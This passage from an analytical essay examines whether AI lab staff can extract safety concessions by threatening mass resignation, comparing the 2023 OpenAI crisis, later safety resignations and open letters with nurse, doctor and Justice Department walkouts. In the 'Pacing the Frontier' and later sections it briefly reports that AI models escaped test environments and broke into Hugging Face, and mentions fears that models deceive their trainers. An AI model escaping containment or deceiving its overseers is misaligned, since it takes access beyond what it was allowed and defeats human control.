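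Others give most of the credit to Microsoft. On the Sunday morning, before the letter existed, Kahn (2023) argued in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* that Nadella held "trump cards". The press reported that the directors were discussing Altman's return by Saturday, so the letter added to existing pressure. The result also suited Microsoft, as Meyer (2023) noted in the headline of *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*. The company avoided the expense of hiring everyone, kept its licence and helped to choose the new directors.

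*Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella denied in court that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement, but acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft. He may not have needed to demand it, because his offer made the staff's threat to leave much more believable, though the offer would have achieved little if they had been content to stay. The testimony doesn't show whether the offer or the threat mattered more.

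A demand about safety would usually lack most of this support:

| | OpenAI, November 2023 | A demand to delay a model for safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the staff's shares | A concession rescued the share sale | A concession would probably lower their value |
| Largest investor | Ready to hire everyone, and content to have Altman back | Likely to want the release |
| Top executives | Mostly on the staff's side | The people refusing |
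| Jobs elsewhere | One offer for the whole group, from a company licensed to use its technology | Separate offers from rivals without a licence |

A safety demand might still have some of these advantages. For example, a rival could offer to hire a whole team, and an investor worried about lawsuits might welcome more testing. But the share of staff who signed for Altman, 97%, is not a reliable forecast of how many would sign for a slower release.

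Money does not fully explain the threat either. Sutskever testified that he was not worried that weekend about losing his equity, although he held about $4 billion of vested shares. Employees who liked Altman and had heard no convincing reason for his dismissal could object to it on principle. Because their interests, loyalties and sense of fairness all favoured signing, the letter can't show how many would have signed against their interests.

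### The loss of a board meant to resist investors

McCauley testified that she had joined the board believing that OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors". The board nevertheless lost to an employee threat backed by an investor's money, which is the most uncomfortable fact for people worried about AI risk.

The dispute was partly about safety, but less than early rumours suggested. When Shear took the job, he wrote that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety", according to Fortune (2023). But McCauley agreed in her deposition that the directors' reasons included misleading statements by Altman about whether new versions of GPT-4 had passed or needed a safety review. She also agreed that he had stalled on adding a safety expert to the board. She was answering leading questions. The directors' main complaint seems to have been that they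 couldn't trust what Altman told them. The two accounts are compatible, because a board that can't trust its chief executive can't check safety either.

According to Toner's account in Heath, the directors had considered several AI safety researchers for the board before the dismissal, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, while Altman generally preferred people with commercial start-up experience. Nadella told the court that he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" because he did not think the challenge was safety. Taylor, who became the new chairman, pointed out that the outgoing directors had formally appointed their successors and said that the mission had not changed. The nonprofit also kept legal control of the company. But directors who remember how their predecessors lost their seats have a reason to hesitate before dismissing Altman again.

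Most of the people working on safety very probably signed the letter, since only 23 employees did not. Sutskever, who also co-led the superalignment team, signed, as did Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for the risks of very advanced AI. Campbell told the court that she signed because she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety, according to a court report reproduced by Sarkari Forms.

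Campbell worried afterwards that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones, and she left at the end of 2024, after a year in which many other safety staff resigned. Her decision to sign in November 2023 was still reasonable, because hundreds of colleagues had already signed by the time she was asked, and her refusal would not have kept the old board in power. To protect that board, safety staff would have had to organise before Monday and promise to stay whatever the others did, but they knew too little about the board's reasons to make that promise.

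## Resignations and open letters over safety and military use at AI labs

The staff who threatened to leave OpenAI in November 2023 wanted their chief executive back. No comparable joint threat over safety or military use has become public at any frontier lab. Staff who objected on those grounds usually either resigned without bargaining first or signed a letter and kept working. Managers therefore rarely had to choose between conceding and losing many staff at once, although they may sometimes have feared a mass departure.

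### The founders of Anthropic and DeepMind

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, resigned in late 2020, and over the next few months a group of colleagues joined him in founding Anthropic. Several of them had built GPT-3, the leading language model of the time. Amodei told the journalist Emily Chang in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that he had left because of distrust and dishonesty.

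Public accounts do not describe the group that left as having jointly threatened to resign over safety beforehand. Ilya Sutskever testified in the Musk lawsuit that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Greg Brockman fired. If Amodei made these his terms for staying, he was at least implicitly threatening to leave, but the terms concerned who should run OpenAI.

OpenAI recovered from the loss well enough to release ChatGPT two years later. Anthropic, the rival its former staff founded, has probably harmed it more than their absence did. OpenAI's managers could hardly have foreseen in 2020 how large Anthropic would become, so they would have greatly underestimated L. Because managers act on the loss they expect, a group may have little leverage even if its departure later proves very damaging.

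DeepMind's founders bargained most successfully before they worked for Google. Lovely recounts that when they sold the company in 2014, they turned down an offer from Facebook that would have paid them twice as much, because Mark Zuckerberg would not guarantee an independent ethics board. Google agreed to set up such a board to govern any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built, and to keep DeepMind's technology away from militaries. After the sale, the founders no longer had a rival offer, and the board met only once, in 2015.

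In 2017 DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google. Google raised the salaries and share awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed. Talks about a more independent legal structure continued until Google ended them in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal. Lovely, whose account of 2017 relies on the New York Times, mentions no explicit threat to resign, but Google seems to have thought that people might leave. The raises made leaving more expensive for the staff, and Google kept control of the lab.

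### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years. Fortune later reported that the team never got close to that amount and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

The promise would have been expensive to keep. If the computing power was worth $5 billion, a fifth of it would be worth $1 billion, or $250 million a year over four years. A team of 25 would then have to be worth $10 million a year per person to justify the promise on commercial grounds alone. These figures are invented, but they suggest why a threat by the team to leave might have failed even if managers had believed it.

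The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). He had evidently raised his concerns internally before leaving, but there is no report that either man offered to stay if the team got its chips. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its work to other groups.

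Others left over the following months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly, told Fortune in August that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the risks of very advanced AI had gone. He thought they had given up one at a time, without coordinating. If fifteen people had announced in April that they would all leave unless the team got its computing power, OpenAI might well have refused, but it would have had to consider the effect of losing them all at once. Instead it could deal with each resignation as a separate, fairly small problem.

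In June 2024, 13 people published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind, and six of the 13 signed anonymously. The signatories asked AI companies to stop using agreements that prevent criticism over risks, to provide an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, to support open criticism, and not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed.

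The signatories did not threaten to resign, and most had already left. OpenAI replied that it valued debate and already had an anonymous hotline. It had dropped its restrictive exit terms a few weeks before the letter, so the letter did not cause that change. In 2025, California passed a law protecting some lab employees who report catastrophic risks. This is close to part of what the signatories wanted, but many other people had also campaigned for it.

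If labs had granted all four requests, later threats to resign would have been stronger, because managers would have had to consider the harm a departing critic could do.

### Anthropic drops a commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready for them. Anthropic abandoned that unilateral commitment in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

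This looks like the kind of event someone might set as a red line. Some people had presumably joined Anthropic partly because of the commitment, but no petition, joint threat or resignation explicitly over the change became public. Mrinank Sharma, who led the company's safeguards research team, had resigned earlier that month, writing that "the world is in peril". CNN (2026) reported that he didn't say why he was leaving, although he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. Anthropic thanked him and pointed out that he was not its head of safety. He may have objected to the coming change, but his letter is not evidence that he did.

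Staff may have argued against it in private. Many probably agreed with Kaplan, because the belief that less careful rivals would take the lead is a common reason for working at Anthropic. A protest would also have been awkward that week because Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's terms for military use of its models, and an employee who admired that refusal would not have wanted to weaken the company.

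Whatever the reason for the silence, a promise by managers gave staff no power to enforce it. Keeping the commitment might also have required Anthropic to stop training while its rivals continued. D would then have been very large, so a threat to resign would have needed many people to join it.

### The Pentagon's terms

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In late February employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter called *We Will Not Be Divided*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) quotes them urging their executives to put aside their differences and "stand together" in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic surveillance or for killing people without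 human oversight. Unions and campaign groups representing workers at Google, Amazon and Microsoft published a similar letter, in which they also demanded more openness about contracts with immigration agencies.

The title referred to the signatories' belief that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other. Each company might refuse if it were sure the others would too, but accept if it feared being the only one to refuse. The same problem keeps individual employees from resigning together. A letter signed by staff at several companies can help by showing that they want the same thing, but they can't promise what their managers will do.

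Nearly 900 people had signed the open letter by March 10, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. Lovely later counted nearly 1,000 from Google and more than 100 from OpenAI. The signatories did not say they would leave if their employers agreed to the Pentagon's terms. Within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, apparently on terms that Anthropic had rejected. Google signed a deal later that spring, after more than 600 of its employees had written to ask Sundar Pichai to keep its models out of classified work.

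Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, resigned in protest at the contract. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Sam Altman had already admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal, and the company had added wording against domestic surveillance of Americans. Both staff and many users had been complaining. The new wording was a real concession, though OpenAI kept the contract, and Kalinowski resigned too late to have caused the change.

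After the government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the company filed two lawsuits. Hours later, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, also submitted a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacity. They argued that punishing a leading American AI company would harm the country's competitiveness. On March 26 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's action, finding that it was probably retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it heard the case.

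A court loses nothing if researchers resign, so the brief could influence the court only by persuasion. Judges may give weight to experts who support a competitor against their own employers' commercial interest. But Anthropic's lawyers had made a strong free speech argument without the experts' help, and nobody can say whether the brief affected the ruling.

Inside Anthropic, staff and managers mostly wanted the same thing. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that researchers complicated the company's later efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. They may have made Amodei less willing to compromise, or given him a useful reason not to. Managers who already favour what their staff demand can accept it without feeling threatened.

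### Pacing the Frontier

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A week later, employees of several frontier labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI systems able to automate AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control them, and that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

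The statement had 1,224 signatures a day after publication. The table shows Andrew Trask's tally from the first evening, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Staff listed on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | about 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | about 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | about 10,200 |
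| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | about 26,300 |

The staff numbers are approximate and include people in sales, law and other jobs, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers focused on senior people and that far more than 4% of the best-known researchers signed.

Many signatories were executives, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. An employee who signed was therefore publicly agreeing with her employer, which took less courage than opposing a contract that managers wanted. The signatures are weak evidence of how many people would resign against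 their managers' wishes.

The signatories asked nothing of their own labs and made no threats. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said they did not want a pause now but wanted the option of one later (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the text was "softpedaling". He thought, for instance, that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean recent security breaches, while signatories might mean the destruction of humanity.

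Mowshowitz defended the vagueness as necessary to get so many signatures, and he was probably right that it helped win support. People could sign whether they wanted to stop training immediately or thought a slowdown might be necessary in five years. But the vagueness also makes the number of signatures nearly useless for estimating p, because the count does not distinguish people who would give up their jobs from people who merely like contingency planning.

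The list of names may still help later organisers. After July, each signatory at Anthropic could see the names of more than 500 colleagues who at least wanted the ability to slow down, and could approach them with little risk. By September, more than 1,300 people across the industry had signed.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, which is usually classed as capabilities research. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, in his view, but they believed that no one else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first.

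He mostly criticized where the race was heading. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. According to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), he disagreed with Anthropic's leaders specifically over whether the United States and China could ever negotiate an alternative to the race.

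Nothing in the reports suggests that Coxon first offered to stay if Anthropic changed course. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes him as writing that preventing a global race might take "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". It is hard to see what he could have asked Anthropic for, since one lab could not impose such a ban on the others. He instead appealed to researchers at all the labs to "take this moment to call for different conditions". He said he was leaving the industry, so no rival would gain what he knew. He later wrote that he left partly because he felt hopeless.

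Several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed the company was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried, as reported in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". CNN reported on September 16, in an article excerpted by Slashdot, that dozens of people across the industry supported Coxon.

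Such open agreement is unusual in any company, and it isn't obviously good for the staff's leverage. Hubinger and Marks could say that their employer's product might kill everyone and still keep working there. A lab that tolerates this gives worried people a way to follow their conscience without leaving, as American officials did in the 1960s when they welcomed a regular dissenter on Vietnam. Managers may learn a lot from such criticism, but it gives them little reason to raise their estimate of p.

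Drake Thomas, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, went further, writing that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance that humanity survives and that he expected a great many colleagues would too. He could not make that trade by resigning alone, because one resignation would hardly change the odds. But if 40 people believed that leaving together would improve the odds by 1%, anyone among them who shared Thomas's view would have a reason to join. His post shows that some people might join a threat to resign together even if it meant losing their equity.

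### What followed, and why

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days and more than 170 million within ten days. Lichtenberg compares it with two earlier resignation posts. Leike's, in May 2024, had 6.1 million views, and Sharma's had about 1 million in its first two days. Leike was much more senior than Coxon and made a similar complaint, so the harm to the employer from losing their work can't explain why Coxon's post got more attention.

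Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had become more hostile to AI, largely because of data centres and electricity prices. By September 2026, polls by Gallup and by The Economist and YouGov had found that at least 71% of respondents opposed a data centre in their area. He also suggests a possible "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true and false warnings equally well. Under either explanation, a researcher who resigns in protest cannot count on getting as much attention as Coxon did.

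Politicians responded within two days. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. By September 16 Amodei had proposed putting independent watchdogs inside AI companies, and Altman and Elon Musk had agreed. Amodei also called for slower development that month, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the call.

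Much of the chief executives' change of tone came before Coxon's post and so cannot be credited to it. Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June. Altman said in July that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials, and that the Hugging Face breach had made OpenAI pause its own training. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), Pachocki said a day before Coxon's post that he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. A few hours before the post, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, publicly asked whether things were moving too fast.

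If the chief executives had a 60% chance of calling for a slowdown in September without the post and an 80% chance with it, the probability that the post made the difference is 20/80, or one in four, assuming it could not have discouraged them. If their chance without the post was 20%, the probability is three in four. The public record doesn't settle whether 60% or 20% is the better estimate, although the statements from June and July favour 60%.

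Whatever influence Coxon had came almost entirely through publicity. If he had left quietly, Anthropic would have lost a recruit who had worked there for four months and very probably changed nothing. The same post would have reached fewer people if he had kept his job, because giving up his unvested shares made him more believable. His departure mattered because of what outsiders learned from it, and managers couldn't undo that by persuading him to return.

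The chief executives also gave up little by calling for a slowdown, because a lab that asks everyone to slow down loses nothing until everyone does. On August 28, OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than its best public one, and it told reporters so on the day Coxon resigned. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training earlier that summer to investigate how their models had broken out of tests, but the breaches were themselves a good reason to pause.

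Fear of losing researchers is a more plausible cause of some smaller changes at OpenAI. Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. The company also moved from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it. It backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers told Curi they had helped bring this about. An OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives have to put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep their best people.

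These cases fit the concession condition fairly well. The most sought-after researchers have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so even a small chance of losing one could outweigh a $25 million donation that OpenAI did not need Brockman to make. But the researchers who claim credit have an interest in seeming influential, and the investor was describing a general rule. OpenAI's spokesperson said the rapid progress of the company's own technology ultimately drove its policy. Curi's sources close to the companies add that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. Any of these reasons could have been enough, and the publicity the researchers generated could have mattered more than the risk that they would leave.

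OpenAI also showed that it was willing to lose some staff when it fired three employees on October 1 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. It said they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. Public reports don't establish whether the employees' views contributed to the decision. Either way, colleagues considering sharing internal evidence with outsiders would have noticed the firings.

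By late November the disagreement inside the labs had sharpened. Madison Mills of Axios spoke to more than two dozen people for the lead story in Allen (2026), *AI employees sound alarm*. Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, some thought that training should stop altogether, and several felt that executives were out of touch with the danger. Most spoke anonymously, and they did not say that they would leave.

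One response discussed at both companies was to keep the strongest models for internal use. That would satisfy staff who mainly fear what the public might do with a model, but would do nothing for those who fear that the model will deceive the people training it. Internal use also would not trigger a pledge to resign if the lab *releases* an unsafe model.

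## Mass resignations by doctors, nurses and government lawyers

Frontier lab staff have made only one large public threat to resign together, but nurses, doctors and government lawyers have made several. In four of the six cases below, the employer or the president gave way before the resignations took effect.

### Finnish nurses, 2007

In autumn 2007 Tehy, Finland's largest nurses' union, demanded a pay rise of 24% over about two and a half years. On October 15 it gave the municipal employers a list of 12,800 members who would all leave their jobs on November 19, instead of calling a strike. They made up about 22% of the college-trained nursing staff in municipal health and social care, according to the emergency bill that the Finnish Government wrote in response, *Hallituksen esitys Eduskunnalle laiksi potilasturvallisuuden varmistamisesta terveydenhuollon työtaistelun aikana* (2007).

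Resigning had a legal advantage over striking. The authorities could postpone a strike for two weeks or more if it endangered vital services, but those rules did not cover mass resignations. However, Eurofound's *Nurses’ union rejects pay offer and calls for industrial action* (2007) reports that nurses who resigned would lose the job security that strikers keep, so Tehy insisted that nobody would return until the employers took everyone back, and told other nurses not to apply for the empty posts. Like a conditional pledge, this tied each nurse's decision to everyone else's, but it applied to returning to work rather than to resigning.

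The overall share of 22% understates the threat, because the resignations were concentrated in intensive care, emergency care, childbirth, urgent surgery and dialysis. In many hospital districts, 40% to 100% of the nurses in these units had given notice. Hospitals started training other staff immediately, but nobody can learn in five weeks to care for a premature baby on a ventilator. The Helsinki district discussed sending sick children to Sweden and Germany.

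The government first said it had no extra money for the nurses. On November 16 Parliament passed a temporary Patient Safety Act. According to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *The President of the Republic Ratified the Patient Safety Act* (2007), the Act let provincial authorities order nurses to work for up to a week at a time, even after they had resigned, and threaten to fine those who refused. Ministers expected to use this power on roughly 10% to 20% of those taking part. In the concession condition, this could have reduced L by far more than 20%, because the authorities would have ordered back the nurses whose absence might kill someone.

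The two sides settled on November 18, the day before the deadline and the day after the Act took effect. Tehy's members got 22% to 28% over four years and a lump sum of €270, according to the union's account in EPSU's *Nurses' mass resignations avoided as union signs deal*. The total percentage was close to what they had demanded, but it was spread over a longer period, so they got between 5% and 6.5% a year instead of about 9%. The other municipal unions had accepted 11% in total, apparently for a shorter contract. The new law may have made the nurses more willing to compromise, so the result doesn't show what the threat would have won without the law.

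Because nobody left, patients lost little beyond some non-urgent treatment. Eurofound's *Controversy over law restricting right to strike in healthcare sector* (2008) reports that 61% of Finns in a poll approved of the planned resignations, but that the prime minister, Matti Vanhanen, accused the nurses of threatening people's lives and wanted to prevent a repeat. During another pay dispute in 2022, a court delayed strikes in intensive care units and the government pushed for a new law restricting strikes, according to STTK's *The new controversial Patient Security Act limits the right to strike* (2022).

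### Czech hospital doctors, 2010–11

In March 2010 the Czech doctors' union, LOK, asked hospital doctors to prepare to leave by the end of the year and look for work abroad. More than 3,000 then signed a promise to resign unless their pay rose to 1.5 to 3 times the national average. At some hospitals as many as 80% signed, according to Radio Prague International's *Thousands of doctors promise to leave hospitals if pay is not increased*.

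Around the end of 2010, the Czech doctors acted on their promise and gave formal notice. BBC News' *Czech doctors go for broke* reported that 3,837 had resigned, effective March 1, 2011, which gave the government about two months to respond. They made up about 24% of the 16,000 physicians mentioned in Radio Prague International's *Czech Republic braces for mass departures of doctors*, a total that presumably covers only hospital doctors.

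The health minister, Leoš Heger, said the threat verged on blackmail and doubted that doctors would carry it out. "Doctors will not simply leave, and if so, they will come back," he said, as quoted in Eurofound's *Hospital doctors' resignation campaign* (2011). A government adviser expected no more than a few hundred doctors to emigrate. If that meant 400, only about one in ten signatories would go abroad.

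There were reasons to doubt that the doctors would leave. According to Štůsek's *Exodus* (2011), they could withdraw their notice until the end of February, and most of the hospitals would have kept them. But the option to withdraw also made it safer to sign, and it meant that the government could still keep everyone by settling in time. Some doctors had somewhere to go, since German hospitals were hiring. One who talked to the BBC was already applying for work in Ireland and Britain, although his savings would last only a month or two.

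Heger planned to change the role of hospitals that lost too many doctors. Eurofound reports that the government also offered hospitals more money but would not guarantee that it would go to doctors' pay, and that the country's 80,000 hospital nurses were divided over supporting a campaign that might leave them out. On February 14, two weeks before the deadline, Heger and the union signed a memorandum that averted the mass departure. Doctors got 5,000 to 8,000 crowns more a month, a rise of about 11% to 16%, as a step towards 1.5 times the average salary by 2013, according to WageIndicator's *Czech Republic* (2011). That target was the bottom of the range they had demanded.

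Eurofound (2012) reported that a year later, medical unions were demanding that Heger keep the promises in the memorandum. The doctors had given up their leverage when they withdrew their notices, and would have had to collect thousands of new ones to regain it. Staff who withdrew a threat in return for a lab's promise of future safety measures would face the same problem.

Slovak doctors copied the campaign later in 2011. Eurofound reports that on September 29 their union submitted the resignations of more than 600 doctors at the University Hospital in Bratislava, which the union said was over half of the hospital's physicians. The Slovak government declared a state of emergency to keep doctors at work, and then settled.

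### South Korean junior doctors, 2024–25

On February 6, 2024, the South Korean government announced that medical schools would admit 5,058 students a year instead of 3,058. Junior doctors at Seoul's five largest hospitals prepared to hand in their resignations on February 19 and leave at six the next morning, according to a news summary by KIHASA, a Korean research institute. About 12,350 of the country's 13,531 junior doctors, or 91%, walked out (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Is a breakthrough finally in sight in Korea's longest ever doctors' strike?*, 2025).

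This was a much larger share than in Finland or the Czech Republic, but the government did not give way for over a year. It ordered the doctors back to work and threatened to revoke their licences. In July 2024 it dropped plans to suspend licences, even for doctors who did not return, according to ABC News' *South Korea will withdraw plan to suspend licenses of striking doctors*. On December 3 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and his decree ordered doctors who had left their posts to return within 48 hours or face punishment. Parliament rejected martial law the next day (Huh, 2025, *Halted medical education and medical residents' training in Korea*).

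The government made concessions in steps. It first reduced the increase for 2025 from 2,000 places to about 1,500. In March 2025 it offered to return to 3,058 places from 2026 if trainees and students came back by the end of the month, according to Times Higher Education's *Korea offers to revoke medical school expansion to end strike* (2025). Few did, but the government went back to 3,058 in April anyway. Yoon had lost office that month, and Lee Jae Myung won the presidential election in June. Junior doctors began returning on September 1, after 18 months away (The Japan Times, 2025), once the government had accepted most of their demands about continuing their training.

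Their win was temporary. Newsday (2026) reported that Lee's government announced a new increase in February 2026, to 3,548 places in 2027 and 3,871 by 2031, and reserved all the extra places for doctors who will train to work outside the big cities. Over five years this adds about 3,340 students, a third of the 10,000 that Yoon had wanted to add.

The harm was considerable, though its size is disputed. Five major hospitals went from a combined surplus of 11 billion won in 2023 to a deficit of more than 200 billion won (about $140 million) in 2024. *3,136 Patients Who Died Without Receiving Timely Treatment* (The Asia Business Daily, 2025) reports an estimate by one lawmaker's office that 3,136 more patients than expected died in the first six months. A medical professor who tracked deaths during the dispute found no verifiable link between the two.

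Part of the disagreement is about which patients were admitted. The share of hospital patients who died rose from 0.81% in earlier years to 1.01% in 2024, but hospitals were turning away people with milder illnesses. *Impact of mass resident physician resignation on inpatient mortality and admissions* (2026) covers eight hospitals, where admissions to four departments fell by 17.4% in the year after the resignations while the death rate stayed about the same. If admissions had fallen that much nationally and none of the patients turned away would have died, the death rate would have risen from 0.81% to 0.98% with no extra deaths.

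*The association of nationwide trainee doctor mass resignations in South Korea* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) likewise found no rise in deaths at a hospital on the island of Jeju, although 83 of its 84 residents and interns had resigned. Spending on inpatients fell by 40%. Neither study could include people who died because they never reached a hospital bed, so they don't rule out serious harm. But they show that senior doctors kept the most urgent care going, which gave the government time to hold out.

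Some of the damage has lasted. At nine national university hospitals outside Seoul, patients filled 73.6% of beds in 2023 but only 56.4% in both 2024 and 2025 (Lim, 2026, *Regional hospital crisis deepens in Korea as staffing shortages persist*). Many senior doctors had also left because of the extra work.

The junior doctors left after a day's notice, so the government had no time to settle before the harm began. Leaving proved that they were willing to go, but it was unclear whether they would stay away longer than Yoon would stay in office. Yoon had made the increase a central policy, so giving it up would have been a much greater loss to him than a pay rise was to the Czech government.

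### Three confrontations at the Justice Department

Lawyers at the US Justice Department have used the threat with far fewer people. From 2001 the National Security Agency ran a secret surveillance programme without court warrants, and President George W. Bush renewed it every few weeks after the department certified that it was lawful. In March 2004 the department's lawyers concluded that part of it was unlawful. James Comey, acting attorney general while John Ashcroft was in hospital, refused to sign the certification. Two White House officials went to the hospital to ask Ashcroft to sign, and he also refused. Bush renewed the programme without the department's certification on March 11.

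Comey, FBI director Robert Mueller and several other senior officials prepared to resign. Comey later told the Senate that Ashcroft's chief of staff had asked him to wait until Ashcroft was well enough to resign with him. Bush met Comey and Mueller on March 12 and agreed to change the programme. He said he had not known until then that so many people might leave.

Bush wrote in his memoirs that he had thought of the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973. President Richard Nixon lost his attorney general and deputy attorney general in one evening because neither would dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The next official in line dismissed him, but the public outcry badly weakened Nixon. Bush was running for re-election in 2004 and could expect similar blame.

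The officials wanted the programme to have a proper legal basis, and did not ask Bush to end surveillance. The agency stopped the most disputed part, the bulk collection of data about internet messages, but resumed it that July with a special court's approval. Bush's concession therefore interrupted just one activity for a few months.

In January 2021, President Donald Trump considered making Jeffrey Clark, a Justice Department official, acting attorney general. Clark wanted to tell Georgia officials that the department had serious concerns about the state's 2020 election, which the department's leaders knew was untrue. On January 3, Richard Donoghue, the acting deputy attorney general, asked the department's division heads by phone what they would do if Clark took over. Those on the call said they would resign.

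According to Donoghue's 2022 testimony to Congress, Trump asked at the White House that evening what he had to lose. Donoghue answered that the whole leadership would resign at once, and that hundreds of others might follow within three days. Steven Engel, another senior official, said nobody would pay attention to Clark's letter because all the news would be about the resignations. Trump dropped the idea.

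Engel's argument is especially useful because it concerned credibility. Trump wanted a letter that people would believe, and a mass resignation would have made it worthless. If what a manager wants depends on the staff's reputation, the manager gives up very little by conceding to their threat to resign. A lab that hopes to cite its own safety tests to reassure the public about a risky model would be in a similar position if the people who ran the tests threatened to leave.

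In the third case, the Justice Department went ahead despite the resignations. On February 10, 2025, Emil Bove, then acting deputy attorney general, ordered prosecutors in Manhattan to drop corruption charges against Eric Adams, the mayor of New York, partly so that Adams could help with immigration enforcement. Danielle Sassoon, who led the Manhattan office, wrote to the attorney general that she was prepared to resign if the order stood. Bove accepted her resignation, as Google's managers had accepted Timnit Gebru's, and moved the case to Washington. Several lawyers there also resigned, and by February 14 at least seven prosecutors had left.

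Bove then told the remaining lawyers in the public corruption section to find someone to sign the request to the court. An experienced prosecutor agreed, reportedly to protect his colleagues, and Bove signed as well. In April the judge dismissed the charges permanently, although the department had wanted to be able to revive them. The prosecutors' letters had made the motives behind the order public and may have influenced the judge, but they did not prevent the dismissal.

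Dropping a case takes one willing lawyer and a few hours. If any one of 20 lawyers could sign the dismissal, and each independently had an 85% chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 would refuse is about 4%. Training a model takes a team months, so researchers can delay it even if some of them keep working. But approving the release of a finished model may take only one signature.

### What the successful threats had in common

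| Case | People who gave notice or threatened to go | Warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2007 | 12,800 (22%) | 5 weeks | Large pay rise |
| Czech Republic, 2011 | 3,837 (about 24%) | 2 months | Smaller pay rise, with more promised |
| South Korea, 2024 | About 12,350 (91%) | 1 day | Increase withdrawn after 14 months, smaller one later |
| Surveillance, 2004 | A group of senior officials | Days | Programme changed |
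| Acting attorney general, 2021 | Most of the department's leaders | Hours | Appointment dropped |
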